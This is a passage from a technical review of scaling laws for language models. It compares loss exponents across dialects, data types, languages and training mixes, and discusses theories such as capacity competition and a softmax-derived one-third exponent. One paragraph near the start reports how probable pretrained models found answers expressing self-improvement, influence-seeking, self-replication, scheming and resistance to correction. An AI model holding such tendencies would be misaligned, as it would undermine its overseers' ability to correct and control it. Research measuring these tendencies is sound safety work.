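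The slopes correlate with the number of English speakers who were online in each country when the corpus was collected (R = 0.82 to 0.84). A tenfold larger population goes with a slope that is better by 0.3 to 0.4% per decade. With only ten varieties, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.82 runs from about 0.4 to 0.96. The three training collections are not independent tests, because they share the same varieties and speaker counts. Canada is an exception to the pattern, since it improves faster than the United States with far fewer speakers.

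Differences in floor could also produce slopes of this size. With a true exponent of 0.15, the reducible fraction of the loss would only need to differ by three percentage points between two varieties. But there is no obvious reason why floors should follow the number of people online, so the correlation is some evidence that models learn the better-represented varieties faster.

The *level* of the loss at small scale showed no clear relation to the number of speakers. Zhao and Ren's formula implies the reverse, because in it a domain's share of the training data affects its coefficient but not its exponent. However, the level also depends on how predictable the sampled texts are, which could hide an effect of the amount of data.

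Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Increasing model size with the number of tokens fixed (the paper gives both 10 billion and about 500 million) produced much the same shifts between varieties as before. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens improved all varieties almost equally. The differences therefore seem to come from model size, although results from a model this small are weak evidence about how larger models respond to more data.

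A third comparison used 28 sets of questions from Anthropic to measure how much probability the models gave to answers that express risky tendencies in an AI system. Answers in favor of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with compute. Answers that express scheming stayed flat or became slightly less likely, and those that express resistance to correction fell by up to 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. An average over all the questions would hide these opposite trends. The results are probabilities, not loss exponents. They are also weak evidence of how a finished assistant would behave, because the models had only been trained to predict text.

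### Other kinds of data

Exponents differ more between very different kinds of data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 22 combinations of model size and data from single-cell biology and found both exponents well above those for general text. At the low end, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found a data exponent of about 0.14 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

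Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. An earlier comparison is by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, who used nearly the same kind of Transformer for images, video and automatically generated mathematics problems. All the fits in this table include a floor:

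| Kind of data | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell biology | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Computer code | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| General text (refitted Chinchilla law) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | | 0.17 |
| Video | 0.24 | | 0.14 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | | 0.10 |

For the first three rows, the compute exponent follows from the other two if developers split compute optimally. Code and general text have almost the same compute exponent, although code gains more from model size and less from data than general text does. Henighan and colleagues list a much lower compute exponent for language, 0.048, but language is the only case where they did not subtract a floor from the loss.

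The two image rows cover the same photographs at different resolutions, and the exponent is nearly twice as large at the lower resolution. An exponent therefore depends on how researchers encode the data as well as what the data are about.

Henighan and colleagues also asked whether their average loss might combine many different trends. They followed the loss on each of a thousand 32 × 32 images as models grew. On essentially every image, the loss fell as a power law plus a constant, and the trends were similar from the easiest images to the hardest. They saw the same pattern in a quick look at random text passages. This is evidence against very different exponents for different examples, but not against steps in the loss on single tokens, because the loss on each image is already an average over 3,072 tokens.

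The exponents for code may be too high. Luo and colleagues fitted a formula with a loss floor of 0.219, and it predicted too high a loss for all three larger runs they tested. For the run with the best balance of model size and data, it predicted a loss of 0.262, but the measured loss was 0.254. That error is 3% of the total loss but about a quarter of the loss above the fitted floor. A more flexible formula with a floor of zero predicted all three runs better. Too high a floor inflates the exponent, so part of the apparent difference between code and other text may come from the fit.

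### Human languages and programming languages

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the same set of exponents for every human language. They trained models in 64 configurations on 1 to 200 languages, which gave them 26,300 measurements of loss on individual languages. In their formula, each language has its own floor and coefficients, but the exponents depend only on the model and the number of languages it is trained on. When they left out the largest models, the models with the most experts or those with the most languages, the formula predicted the missing losses with a typical error of 0.033. On a larger model trained for longer, the error rose to 0.173. Shared exponents therefore predict loss fairly accurately within the range of the original experiments, but this doesn't prove that the languages have equal exponents, because the formula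 never allows them to differ.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted six languages separately and got very different exponents. They trained models on one language with a vocabulary of its own, on one language with a multilingual vocabulary, and on many languages together. Each cell gives the exponent, which their fits force to be the same for model size and data, followed by the fitted floor in brackets:

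| Language | Own vocabulary, one language | Multilingual vocabulary, one language | Multilingual vocabulary, many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.41 (0.67) | 0.63 (0.83) | 0.16 (0) |
| French | 0.64 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.66) | 0.19 (0) |
| Russian | 0.63 (0.82) | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.20 (0) |
| Chinese | 0.46 (1.08) | 0.49 (1.18) | 0.21 (0.39) |
| Hindi | 0.39 (0.52) | 0.43 (0.63) | 0.18 (0) |
| Swahili | 0.26 (0) | 0.30 (0) | 0.18 (0) |

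The exponent for English alone ranges from 0.16 to 0.63, a wider gap than between any two languages in the same column. For the first five languages, a higher floor always goes with a higher exponent, as one would expect if the data constrain the two poorly.

It may also explain why Longpre and colleagues describe the curves in the first column as nearly parallel. When compute increases a hundredfold, from 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fitted laws for English, French, Russian and Chinese imply apparent exponents of only 0.09 to 0.13 for the total loss.

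Programming languages show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 60 models on each of seven languages, with up to 3.1 billion parameters and 64 billion tokens. Python had the largest exponents and Rust had notably smaller ones, a difference they attribute to Rust's stricter rules. But Python also had the highest fitted floor, so its larger exponents may again be partly a result of the fit.

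Their other fits show how unstable such exponents can be. For translation between pairs of programming languages, the model-size exponents range from 0.07 to 1.32. In one pooled fit the exponent is 6.4, which would mean that doubling the model's size divides the part of the loss that depends on size by more than 80.

Yang and colleagues predict the loss of a model trained on several languages by averaging the languages' exponents, weighted by each language's share of the training data. In a sum of power laws, however, the exponents should be weighted by each language's share of the loss, which changes with scale. An average with fixed data shares as weights would miss the bend that a mixture produces in the loss curve. Training on other languages can also change a language's exponent, much as removing code from the full training mix lowered the data exponent on a coding benchmark from 0.45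 to 0.18 in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026).

### How fast the measured differences would bend the total

The exponent of a sum of power laws falls at a rate equal to the variance of the components' exponents, so these measurements give an estimate of the bend. The table assumes that the components in each row have equal loss shares:

| Components | Compute exponents | Floor subtracted | Fall in the total's exponent per decade |
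|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian and Sri Lankan English | differ by at most 0.006 | no | 0.00002 |
| Code and general text | 0.185 and 0.178 | yes | 0.00003 |
| STEM and humanities | 0.098 and 0.146 | no | 0.001 |
| Images at two resolutions | 0.10 and 0.19 | yes | 0.005 |
| Six human languages, first column of ATLAS | 0.13 to 0.32 | yes | 0.010 |

For subjects and dialects, the exponent of the total loss changes little as compute grows. With the STEM and humanities numbers, it would fall from 0.123 at 10^20 operations to 0.115 at 10^26. A forecaster who assumed a constant 0.123 would predict a loss about 5% too low at 10^26. Over the two orders of magnitude of compute that Held and colleagues measured, the exponent would fall by less than 0.003, which is too small a change to detect in a typical scaling study.

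The last row would matter for forecasts, but it relies on exponents that seem to depend heavily on the fitted floors. There is also some evidence against a drift that fast, at least for code. Ferbach and colleagues recount that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models that used at most a 10,000th of its compute. If the exponent had fallen by 0.010 per decade, a forecast that held it constant would have put the reducible loss about a sixth too low after four decades of compute. A fitted floor could have hidden part of such an error, so this test is not decisive.

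Finer components could differ more than these broad groups do, because humanities and STEM are themselves averages over many subjects, and splitting a group can only add to the variance of the exponents. For the exponent of the total loss to fall by 0.02 per decade, the components' exponents would need a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly four times that of the STEM and humanities pair.

The results of Held and colleagues are also limited by scale, because their models used far less compute than frontier models do. A component of the loss that falls slowly with compute may contribute little at small scale and more at larger scale. Suppose one component makes up 5% of the reducible loss at 10^20 operations and has an exponent of 0.02, while everything else has an exponent of 0.12. At first, this component lowers the exponent of the total reducible loss by only 0.001 for each tenfold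 increase in compute. By 10^26 operations, it makes up 17% of the reducible loss, and the total's exponent falls three times as fast.

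## How the training mix changes the exponent

The comparisons of subjects and dialects kept the training mix fixed while the models grew. Changing the mix changes the loss on each domain and may also change its exponent. In theory, a domain's exponent at large scale depends on which kinds of text the mix contains and on whether their shares shift as models grow. If the shares stay fixed, their exact sizes affect the slope only at intermediate scales.

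### Reweighting the test and changing the training

Changing the evaluation weights changes only the proportions in which the loss curves are added, so an analyst can calculate the new slope from the existing curves. Suppose code and news have exponents of 0.3 and 0.1 and contribute equally to the reducible loss. Tripling the evaluation weight of code raises its share of that loss from 50% to 75% and the local exponent from 0.20 to 0.25.

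Tripling the share of code in the *training* mix changes the loss curves. The loss on code falls, and the loss on news probably rises, because the model sees less news and may devote less of its capacity to it. A forecaster can't predict these changes from the old curves alone, and needs either new training runs or a theory of how domains interact.

### Data-mixing laws

Formulas that predict loss from the training shares are called data-mixing laws. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, which they trained on code and web text in five proportions. At a fixed model size and number of steps, the loss on each domain, minus a constant, fell exponentially as that domain's share rose. For more domains, with h_j as domain j's share of the training tokens, they use

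L_i(h) = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + …)

A negative t_ij means that training on text from domain j improves predictions on domain i. After being fitted to 24 mixes of code, books and web text, the formula predicted the losses for eight other mixes with an average error of 0.037 nats on code and under 0.01 nats on books and web text. In a test with five broader domains, most pairs of domains hardly affected each other.

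This formula does not include scale, so to predict larger runs, Ye and colleagues fit separate power laws for each mix, first in training steps and then in model size, and apply the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. This allows the exponents to differ between mixes, but Ye and colleagues do not establish whether they do. Using models of up to 410 million parameters, they chose a mix for a 1-billion-parameter model, which then reached the default mix's final loss with 73% as many training steps.

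They also ranked 20 mixes by loss at several model sizes, and at most 10 of the mixes kept the same order at every size. Unless noise explains the reversals, the effect of the mix depends on model size. But two loss curves with the same exponent can cross if both their floors and their coefficients differ, so the reversals aren't evidence of different exponents.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put mix and scale into one formula:

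L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + C_2 h_2^γ_2 + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this "additive" law the mix affects only the floor. The "joint" law also lets A and B depend on the mix, and the "full" law does the same for α and β. The language models used to fit the laws had 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on seven domains. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the total loss, in predicting the loss of larger models, which had 3 billion parameters in the language experiments.

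| Law | What the mix affects | Language | Text and images | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Floor | 1.39 | 0.62 | 2.55 |
| Joint | Floor and coefficients | 1.30 | 0.58 | 2.21 |
| Full | Floor, coefficients and exponents | 1.21 | 0.60 | 2.04 |

Shukor and colleagues conclude that variable exponents bring no significant improvement and that the full law extrapolates worse than the joint law. Their averages don't clearly support the second claim, since the full law did slightly better for language and vision. In another language experiment, with four domains, it did slightly worse (1.00% versus 0.90%).

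The test also has little power to detect a change in exponent. With a loss of 2.4 nats and a floor of 1.8, an error of 1.3% is about 5% of the reducible loss. When model size and data both double, as they roughly did here, a mistake of 0.07 in the exponents would produce an error of that size. So the result is compatible with both constant exponents and exponents that differ fairly widely between mixes.

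The mix-dependent floor is hard to take literally. Consider a model with unlimited capacity and data that predicts the whole training mix perfectly. If a domain makes up 10% of the mix, the model gives any document from that domain at least a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of that domain alone would. Its loss on the whole document is therefore at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most about 0.002 nats per token. In practice, the loss per token often differs between mixes by 0.1 nats or more. Most of what the additive law treats as a permanent floor must therefore be loss that shrinks slowly with scale, so extrapolating the law far will overestimate the loss on domains that the mix neglects.

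### Domains that compete for capacity

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) uses the list-of-skills model of Michaud and colleagues to derive how domains interact. Each domain's skills follow Zipf's law with a different exponent. The domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar, but have separate rare ones. A model has room for only a fixed number of skills, so once it has learned the shared ones, the domains compete for the remaining capacity.

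If the model learns x_i skills of domain i, its reducible loss there is c_i x_i^(-b_i). Training minimizes the average over the training mix:

h_1 c_1 x_1^(-b_1) + h_2 c_2 x_2^(-b_2) + …, where x_1 + x_2 + … = N

This leaves out the shared skills, which take up a negligible part of a large model.

Dai and Zheng give an approximate solution for domains with similar exponents. The limit for unequal exponents is a further calculation from the same setup. At the minimum, one more skill must reduce the average loss by the same amount, λ, in every domain, because otherwise the model could improve by dropping a skill in one domain and learning one in another:

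h_i c_i b_i x_i^(-(1+b_i)) = λ

So x_i is proportional to (h_i/λ)^(1/(1+b_i)). As the model grows, λ falls, and the domain with the smallest exponent, b_min, takes up more and more of the capacity. In the end it has nearly all of it, so λ falls as N^(-(1+b_min)). Substituting this into x_i gives the loss on every other domain:

L_i − E_i ∝ N^(-b_i(1+b_min)/(1+b_i))

Suppose two domains have b = 0.1 and b = 0.5. A model trained only on the second would improve on it with an exponent of 0.5. When the two are mixed, the second domain's exponent falls to 0.5 × 1.1/1.5, or about 0.37, because its share of the model's capacity shrinks as the model grows. The first domain's exponent stays at 0.1.

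In general, competition divides the gap between a domain's exponent and the smallest one by 1 + b_i. Domains in a mix should therefore have more similar exponents than they would separately, and the total should bend less. The effect is slight when the exponents are small. In the previous section, the apparent exponents were 0.098 for STEM and 0.146 for humanities, and competition would lower the humanities exponent only to 0.140.

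The training shares don't appear in the limiting exponent, but they do affect how quickly the curve gets there. The next table follows the domain with b = 0.5, with c = 1 for both domains:

| Capacity N | Its part of the capacity, half the training mix | Its local exponent | Its part of the capacity, 90% of the mix | Its local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 34% | 0.40 | 74% | 0.46 |
| 10^6 | 7% | 0.37 | 26% | 0.39 |
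| 10^9 | 1% | 0.37 | 5% | 0.37 |

The two mixes have almost the same exponent at a billion skills but different exponents at a thousand, so someone who compared them only at a thousand might conclude that the mix sets the exponent. At a billion skills, the mixes still differ in the coefficient, and the loss on this domain is about half as high when the domain makes up 90% of the mix as when it makes up 50%.

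### How well the capacity theory fits

Taken alone, the capacity argument has an implausible consequence. If the model divides its capacity to minimize the training average, the best training mix is simply the set of evaluation weights, whereas in practice the best mix often differs a lot from the test. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for limited data:

L_i = E_i + c_i x_i^(-b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(-a_i)

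The new term gives more weight to domains that are harder to learn. It involves no competition, and when the shares are fixed, h_i affects its coefficient but not its exponent.

The test of the theory used 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mix of 17 domains. On mixes held out from the fit, the theory's average error was 2.06% with the capacity term alone and 1.53% with the data term added. The additive law of Shukor and colleagues had an average error of 2.21% and needed 595 fitted parameters, compared with 51 and 85 for the two versions of the theory. Because all 64 models had the same size and amount of training data, the test provides good evidence about how loss depends on the mix at that scale but no evidence about how the exponents change.

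Dai and Zheng's tests at larger scale are more relevant. They fitted the theory to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mix for a model with 700 million. This mix gave a lower loss than the best mix for the smaller models. In a second test, going from 122 million to 1 billion parameters, their mix matched one that the additive law had chosen using results at the larger size. The theory evidently predicts the direction in which the best mix shifts. But choosing a good mix doesn't require accurate exponents, and neither test compares a domain's slope when it is trained on alone with its slope in a mix.

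Longpre and colleagues fitted exponents to six languages, which allows a rough comparison of that kind. The exponents were closer together in models trained on many languages than in models trained on one, as competition predicts, but they were much closer than the formula implies. The exponent for English should have fallen from 0.63 to 0.50, but it fell to 0.16. The exponent for Swahili, the smallest of the six, also changed, though the formula predicts no change. Most of the fitted floors also dropped to zero, so the comparison is not good evidence for the theory.

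### Mixes that change with scale

Changing the domains' shares with scale can change the limiting exponent. In the two-domain example, suppose the developer increases the ratio of the second domain's share to the first's in proportion to N^m. The second domain's exponent becomes 0.5(1.1 + m)/1.5. Restoring it to 0.5 requires m = 0.4, or a 16-fold increase in the ratio for every thousandfold increase in capacity. The first domain's share then shrinks toward zero, and its data term falls more slowly.

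Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for linear regression in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*. A learner has n examples from a target domain, which is also the test domain, and n^γ examples from an auxiliary domain. The same function generates the answers in both, but rare patterns may be more common in the auxiliary data. If γ = 1, the proportions stay fixed as n grows, and the best achievable exponent for the mix equals the better of the two exponents for the separate datasets. If the auxiliary data cover rare patterns better, adding them raises the exponent, and in the limit any fixed share, whether 1% or 50%, raises it by the same amount.

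A mixture can have a higher exponent than either dataset alone only if the auxiliary share changes with scale. In Wu and colleagues' simulation settings, target data alone give an exponent of 0.77. If γ = 0.75, a million target examples come with about 32,000 auxiliary ones, and 100 million come with a million. The auxiliary data alone then give an exponent of 0.75, but the combination gives 0.88. The target data are enough to learn the common patterns, and a shrinking proportion of auxiliary data is enough for the rare ones. This improvement requires auxiliary data that are much richer in rare patterns and a γ between about 0.55 and 1.

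The language model experiment agrees only loosely with the theory. It used a model with 81.5 million parameters, trained on 4 to 20 million tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, along with text from six other domains. The model improved faster with both sources than with either alone at γ = 1.25, but not noticeably faster at 0.75 or 1.75. The theory allows such a gain only when γ is below 1. The growth rate of the auxiliary data seems to matter, but a fivefold range of data is too narrow to establish an exponent.

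### Filtering, pruning and synthetic data

Fixed domain shares do not change the limiting exponent because there are only a few domains, and raising a domain's share from 10% to 20% doubles the frequency of every skill in it, common or rare. Filtering individual documents can change the exponent because it can make rare skills more frequent relative to common ones by a factor that grows without limit as skills get rarer.

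The memorizing learner from Hutter's theory shows the effect. Let feature i have a frequency proportional to i^(-(a+1)) in the test text and i^(-(c+1)) in the training text. After n examples the learner has met the features up to a rank of about n^(1/(c+1)), so its error falls as

n^(-a/(c+1))

If the two distributions are the same, the exponent is the familiar a/(a+1). A flatter training distribution, with a smaller c, gives a larger exponent. If the developer chooses the best distribution anew for each n, the exponent rises to a. For a = 0.34, the exponent is 0.25 when the distributions are the same and 0.34 when the developer chooses the best one for each n.

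*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a mismatch between training and test proportions can help in many settings, even when there is no transfer between components. Wu and colleagues report that their best proportions improved both the exponent and the coefficient in a memorization model of this kind.

Filtering improves the return on training compute, but the developer must search much more text than the model trains on. Finding one example of each of the K most common features takes about K^(a+1) examples of ordinary text. With a = 0.34, finding ten times as many useful examples takes 22 times as much raw text. Filtering doesn't make rare knowledge more common on the internet, so the exponent measured against the text collected is still a/(a+1).

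A stronger claim, and the best-known one about pruning, comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022), which argues that discarding the right examples can beat power-law scaling. As Hamidieh and colleagues summarize the result, error can fall exponentially with dataset size, given a good measure of which examples to keep. The memorizing learner can't do this, because it learns at most one feature from each example. An exponential decline requires each new example to remove a constant fraction of the remaining error. This is more plausible for a task with one underlying rule than for a long list of unrelated facts, which is a reason for caution about applying the result to language models.

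There is less evidence on synthetic data. Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a student model trained on a teacher's labels has a better exponent than its teacher. In experiments by Held and colleagues, performance on humanities questions caught up with performance on STEM questions faster when the training text included synthetic rephrasings than when it was only filtered web text. The test questions were the same, so the floors of the test text can't explain the difference. But the training collections differ in many other ways, and neither result isolates the effect of synthetic text on the exponent for ordinary language.

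### Measured exponents under different mixes

Some changes of data appeared to affect only the coefficient, as when Wang and colleagues chose training samples by learning time. Wu and colleagues describe a model by Hashimoto (2021) in which the mix affects only the coefficient, and some theorists hold that this is true of data in general.

The main evidence on the other side is that the data exponent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 0.45 to 0.18 when the training mix contained no code. This doesn't contradict the theory of fixed shares, because removing a domain altogether can alter a limiting exponent. Hamidieh and colleagues go further and propose a formula in which the exponent varies continuously with each domain's share. They fitted it to 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. On models held out from the fit, it explained 92% of the variance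 on HumanEval, against 41% for a formula that ignores the mix.

These exponents are uncertain, though, because larger models in the sample tend to have more training data, which makes the effects of model size and data hard to separate. Fits of nearly equal quality gave data exponents that differed by a factor of ten. The estimated effects of the mix were more stable, but the 52 mixes vary in essentially two ways, one of which is mostly the share of code.

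A small controlled experiment in the same study avoids some of these problems. Hamidieh and colleagues used their formula to predict the best and the worst mix for each of three tests, and trained models on both mixes and on a balanced one. The smaller models had 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens, and the larger ones 150 million and 5 billion, which is about eight times the compute. At both sizes and on all three tests, the predicted best mix gave a lower loss than the predicted worst. The published losses also imply apparent compute exponents, with no floor subtracted:

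| Test | Predicted best mix | Balanced mix | Predicted worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On HumanEval the mixes rank as expected, but their exponents differ by far less than 0.45 and 0.18 do. Subtracting a floor from the loss would widen the gap, because the same floor is a larger part of a lower loss. With a floor of 0.3 bits per byte, for example, the best and worst mixes would have exponents of 0.31 and 0.22. On the other two tests the balanced mix improved more slowly than the supposedly worst one, so noise between runs may be as large as the effect. Even a real difference over an eightfold range of compute could fade as models grow, as the capacity theory predicts.

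## Explanations that do not rest on a mixture of tasks

Changing the training mix seems to move measured exponents only a little, except in extreme cases such as removing all the code. We would expect this if the exponent didn't come from the data at all. Liu and Gore take that view and derive fixed exponents from the way language models are built. Other researchers trace the exponent to the geometry of the data or to correlations between words, rather than to a list of skills. Several of these theories still contain a sum over components that are not tasks.

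### An exponent of one third from softmax

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To give one token almost all the probability, the model has to raise that token's logit far above the others, and the training signal weakens as the gap grows.

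Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this effect in a very small network. A "student" with one layer and a softmax learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" of the same shape. The student's weights soon pointed in the same direction as the teacher's, and after that they mainly grew. A single number then describes the student's progress, the spread s (the standard deviation) of its logits. If the teacher's predictions are sharply peaked, the reducible loss falls as 1/s and its gradient as 1/s². Training increases s at a rate proportional to the gradient, so

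ds/dt ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ t^(1/3) and L − E ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(-1/3)

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. The exponent stayed at one third when the researchers gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a network to classify handwritten digits.

Liu and colleagues derive the 1/s differently, but it can also be derived by averaging the loss over predictions. Suppose the right token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by r times s. The loss on that prediction is then roughly e^(-rs), and the average loss is a sum of exponentials. By the gamma-function identity used earlier for skills, this sum falls as 1/s if small values of r are all about equally common. This condition is mild and doesn't require a power law in the text. But the data could still change the exponent by changing how common small values of r are. If their density were proportional to r,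 the loss would fall as 1/s² and the time exponent would be one half.

The exponent of one third holds only while the student's spread, s, is large but far below the teacher's. The published expansion of the loss implies a local exponent of about 0.41 when s is a tenth of the teacher's spread, and 0.60 when it is three tenths. For language, Liu and colleagues estimate a target spread of at least 6.9 and put the start of the peaked regime at about 4.6. If the true spread were 6.9, there would be almost no range over which the exponent was close to one third. However, the estimate assumes normally distributed logits and the same average entropy as text. In real text, many tokens are nearly certain, which requires a much larger spread. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the mechanism governs language models.

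Measurements on the Pythia models are more direct. Liu and Gore evaluated eight models at 13 checkpoints each, dropped the first one or two checkpoints, and fitted a separate loss floor for each model. When they left the exponent free, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 in the four models they report. Michaud's group had measured exponents of only 0.037 to 0.06 for training steps in the same family. The floor probably explains most of the difference. If further training could remove 0.4 nats from a loss of 3 nats, an exponent of one third would appear as 0.044 on a plot of the total loss.

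The logits fit the theory less well. Their spread first grew with an exponent near one third and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were rotating instead of growing, as they did in a version of the toy network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The loss followed the same exponent in that version, but the theory doesn't derive the exponent for that case.

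### Width, depth and the fits to three model families

The hypothesis of "neural scaling universality" combines the time exponent with exponents for width and depth. A model whose internal vectors have m dimensions (its width) represents far more than m features, so the features have to overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference adds a loss term proportional to 1/m. Another term falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, because the layers act like repeated noisy estimates whose errors partly cancel.

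A Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so both loss terms fall as N^(-1/3). In ordinary pretraining, each step uses new text, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, and the data exponent is also one third. The compute exponent is then one sixth. According to Liu and Gore, the data affect the coefficients of these terms but not the exponents.

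They test the formula on Pythia, on the Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, another family of models:

| Models | What the fit excludes | Exponents when left free | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, training time | First one or two checkpoints | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, width and depth | Two smallest of eight models | Not left free | 1 and 1 |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 runs, those with the least data | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1, 1 and 0.33 |
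| Farseer | 80 of 404 runs, those with the highest loss | Model size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

The agreement is good but not exact, and excluding some runs makes it look somewhat better than it is. Liu and Gore dropped runs with too little training because the formula describes only large, well-trained models. They chose how many to drop by minimizing the average standard error of the fitted constants, with the exponents held at their predicted values. Standard errors shrink when the formula fits well, so this rule tends to keep the runs that agree with the formula.

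The quoted errors also understate the uncertainty. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, while Besiroglu's group got 0.37 using total model size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. One third is a reasonable summary of these values, but they don't rule out moderate differences between kinds of text.

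Liu and Gore also report that the lowest loss at each compute budget follows the predicted one-sixth law. This adds little evidence, because they found the optimal points using fits that already assumed exponents of one third. One sixth (about 0.167) lies between the two published Chinchilla values of 0.155 and 0.178.

None of these fits varies the training text within a family, so they don't test the claim that data change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore list that test as future work.

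### Evidence on depth

Liu and colleagues measured how much each layer of Pythia changes a token's internal vector. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers each turned the vector by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. The average angle was smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. This is evidence against the idea that each layer adds a new level of abstraction, at least for most layers.

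Two explanations remain. The layers may make independent errors that average out, which gives an exponent of 1, or they may approximate a smooth process in small steps. In a toy network that learned a smooth process, the depth exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 later. So an exponent of 1 in a real model could also come from a smooth process that the model has not finished learning. Liu and colleagues favor the first explanation because successive layers change the vector in nearly unrelated directions.

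*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the data affect the depth exponent. Attention is the part of a Transformer that combines information from earlier tokens. The paper compared linear attention with the usual softmax attention on artificial tasks that controlled how much the data varied in each direction. On the easier task, linear attention learned strong directions in a few layers but needed many more to learn weak ones. The loss on each direction could fall exponentially with depth, and these losses added up to a power law whose exponent depended on the data. This is again a mixture of exponentials, with directions as the components.

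A single layer of softmax attention solved that task, so the researchers used a harder one, in which the model had to average the labels of the two context items most similar to a test item. The loss then fell roughly as 1/ℓ toward a plateau for every dataset tested, and strong and weak directions improved together. So nonlinearity can remove the dependence on the data. But part of the result comes from the design of this simplified model. Every layer reads the same fixed context and the output averages the layers' predictions, so the loss must fall as 1/ℓ once the errors have a stable size and correlation. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in versions closer to a standard Transformer.

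### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues removed power laws from the data. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, treated each node as a token, and produced sequences by moving from node to node along randomly chosen edges. They then trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next node. On such a walk, all of the roughly 107,000 possible transitions are equally common in the long run.

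On equally common items, the error of Hutter's memorizing learner would fall exponentially. The Transformer's loss instead fell as a power law plus a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in data. The best exponential fit had a squared error about 7 times that of the power-law fit for model size and 24 times for data. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not.

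At least for training data, the loss falls gradually because the model has to estimate probabilities instead of memorizing single answers, and estimates improve gradually with more examples. Barkeshli and colleagues show that counting transitions gives a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. The measured exponents are lower, at 0.75 and, for a smaller graph, 0.68. These may be slopes over a limited range rather than constants of the task. The researchers also warn that their graph results depended on a careful search over training settings and that most fits were sensitive to the range of data included.

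They then trained similar models on text of increasing complexity. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. Small Transformers generated the next two kinds:

| Training text | Estimated floor (nats) | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
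| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents vary by about 0.05 to 0.13 between fits, so the only clear change is the drop in the model-size exponent after the first row. The last step is flat, although Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decline toward natural language.

The universality hypothesis does not easily explain that drop. These models grew only in width, so an inverse-width law predicts a model-size exponent between 0.5 and 1, depending on the embedding table's share of the parameters. But all four kinds of text used the same vocabulary, so the predicted exponent should be the same for each. A defender could reply that bigram text is too unpredictable to count as peaked, but this applies more to the softmax argument than to the width argument.

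The training method may have mattered about as much as the text. With standard rules for initial weights and learning rates, two-layer models trained on real web text had a model-size exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50. The context length and batch size also differed between these experiments, so the cause of the lower exponent is uncertain.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

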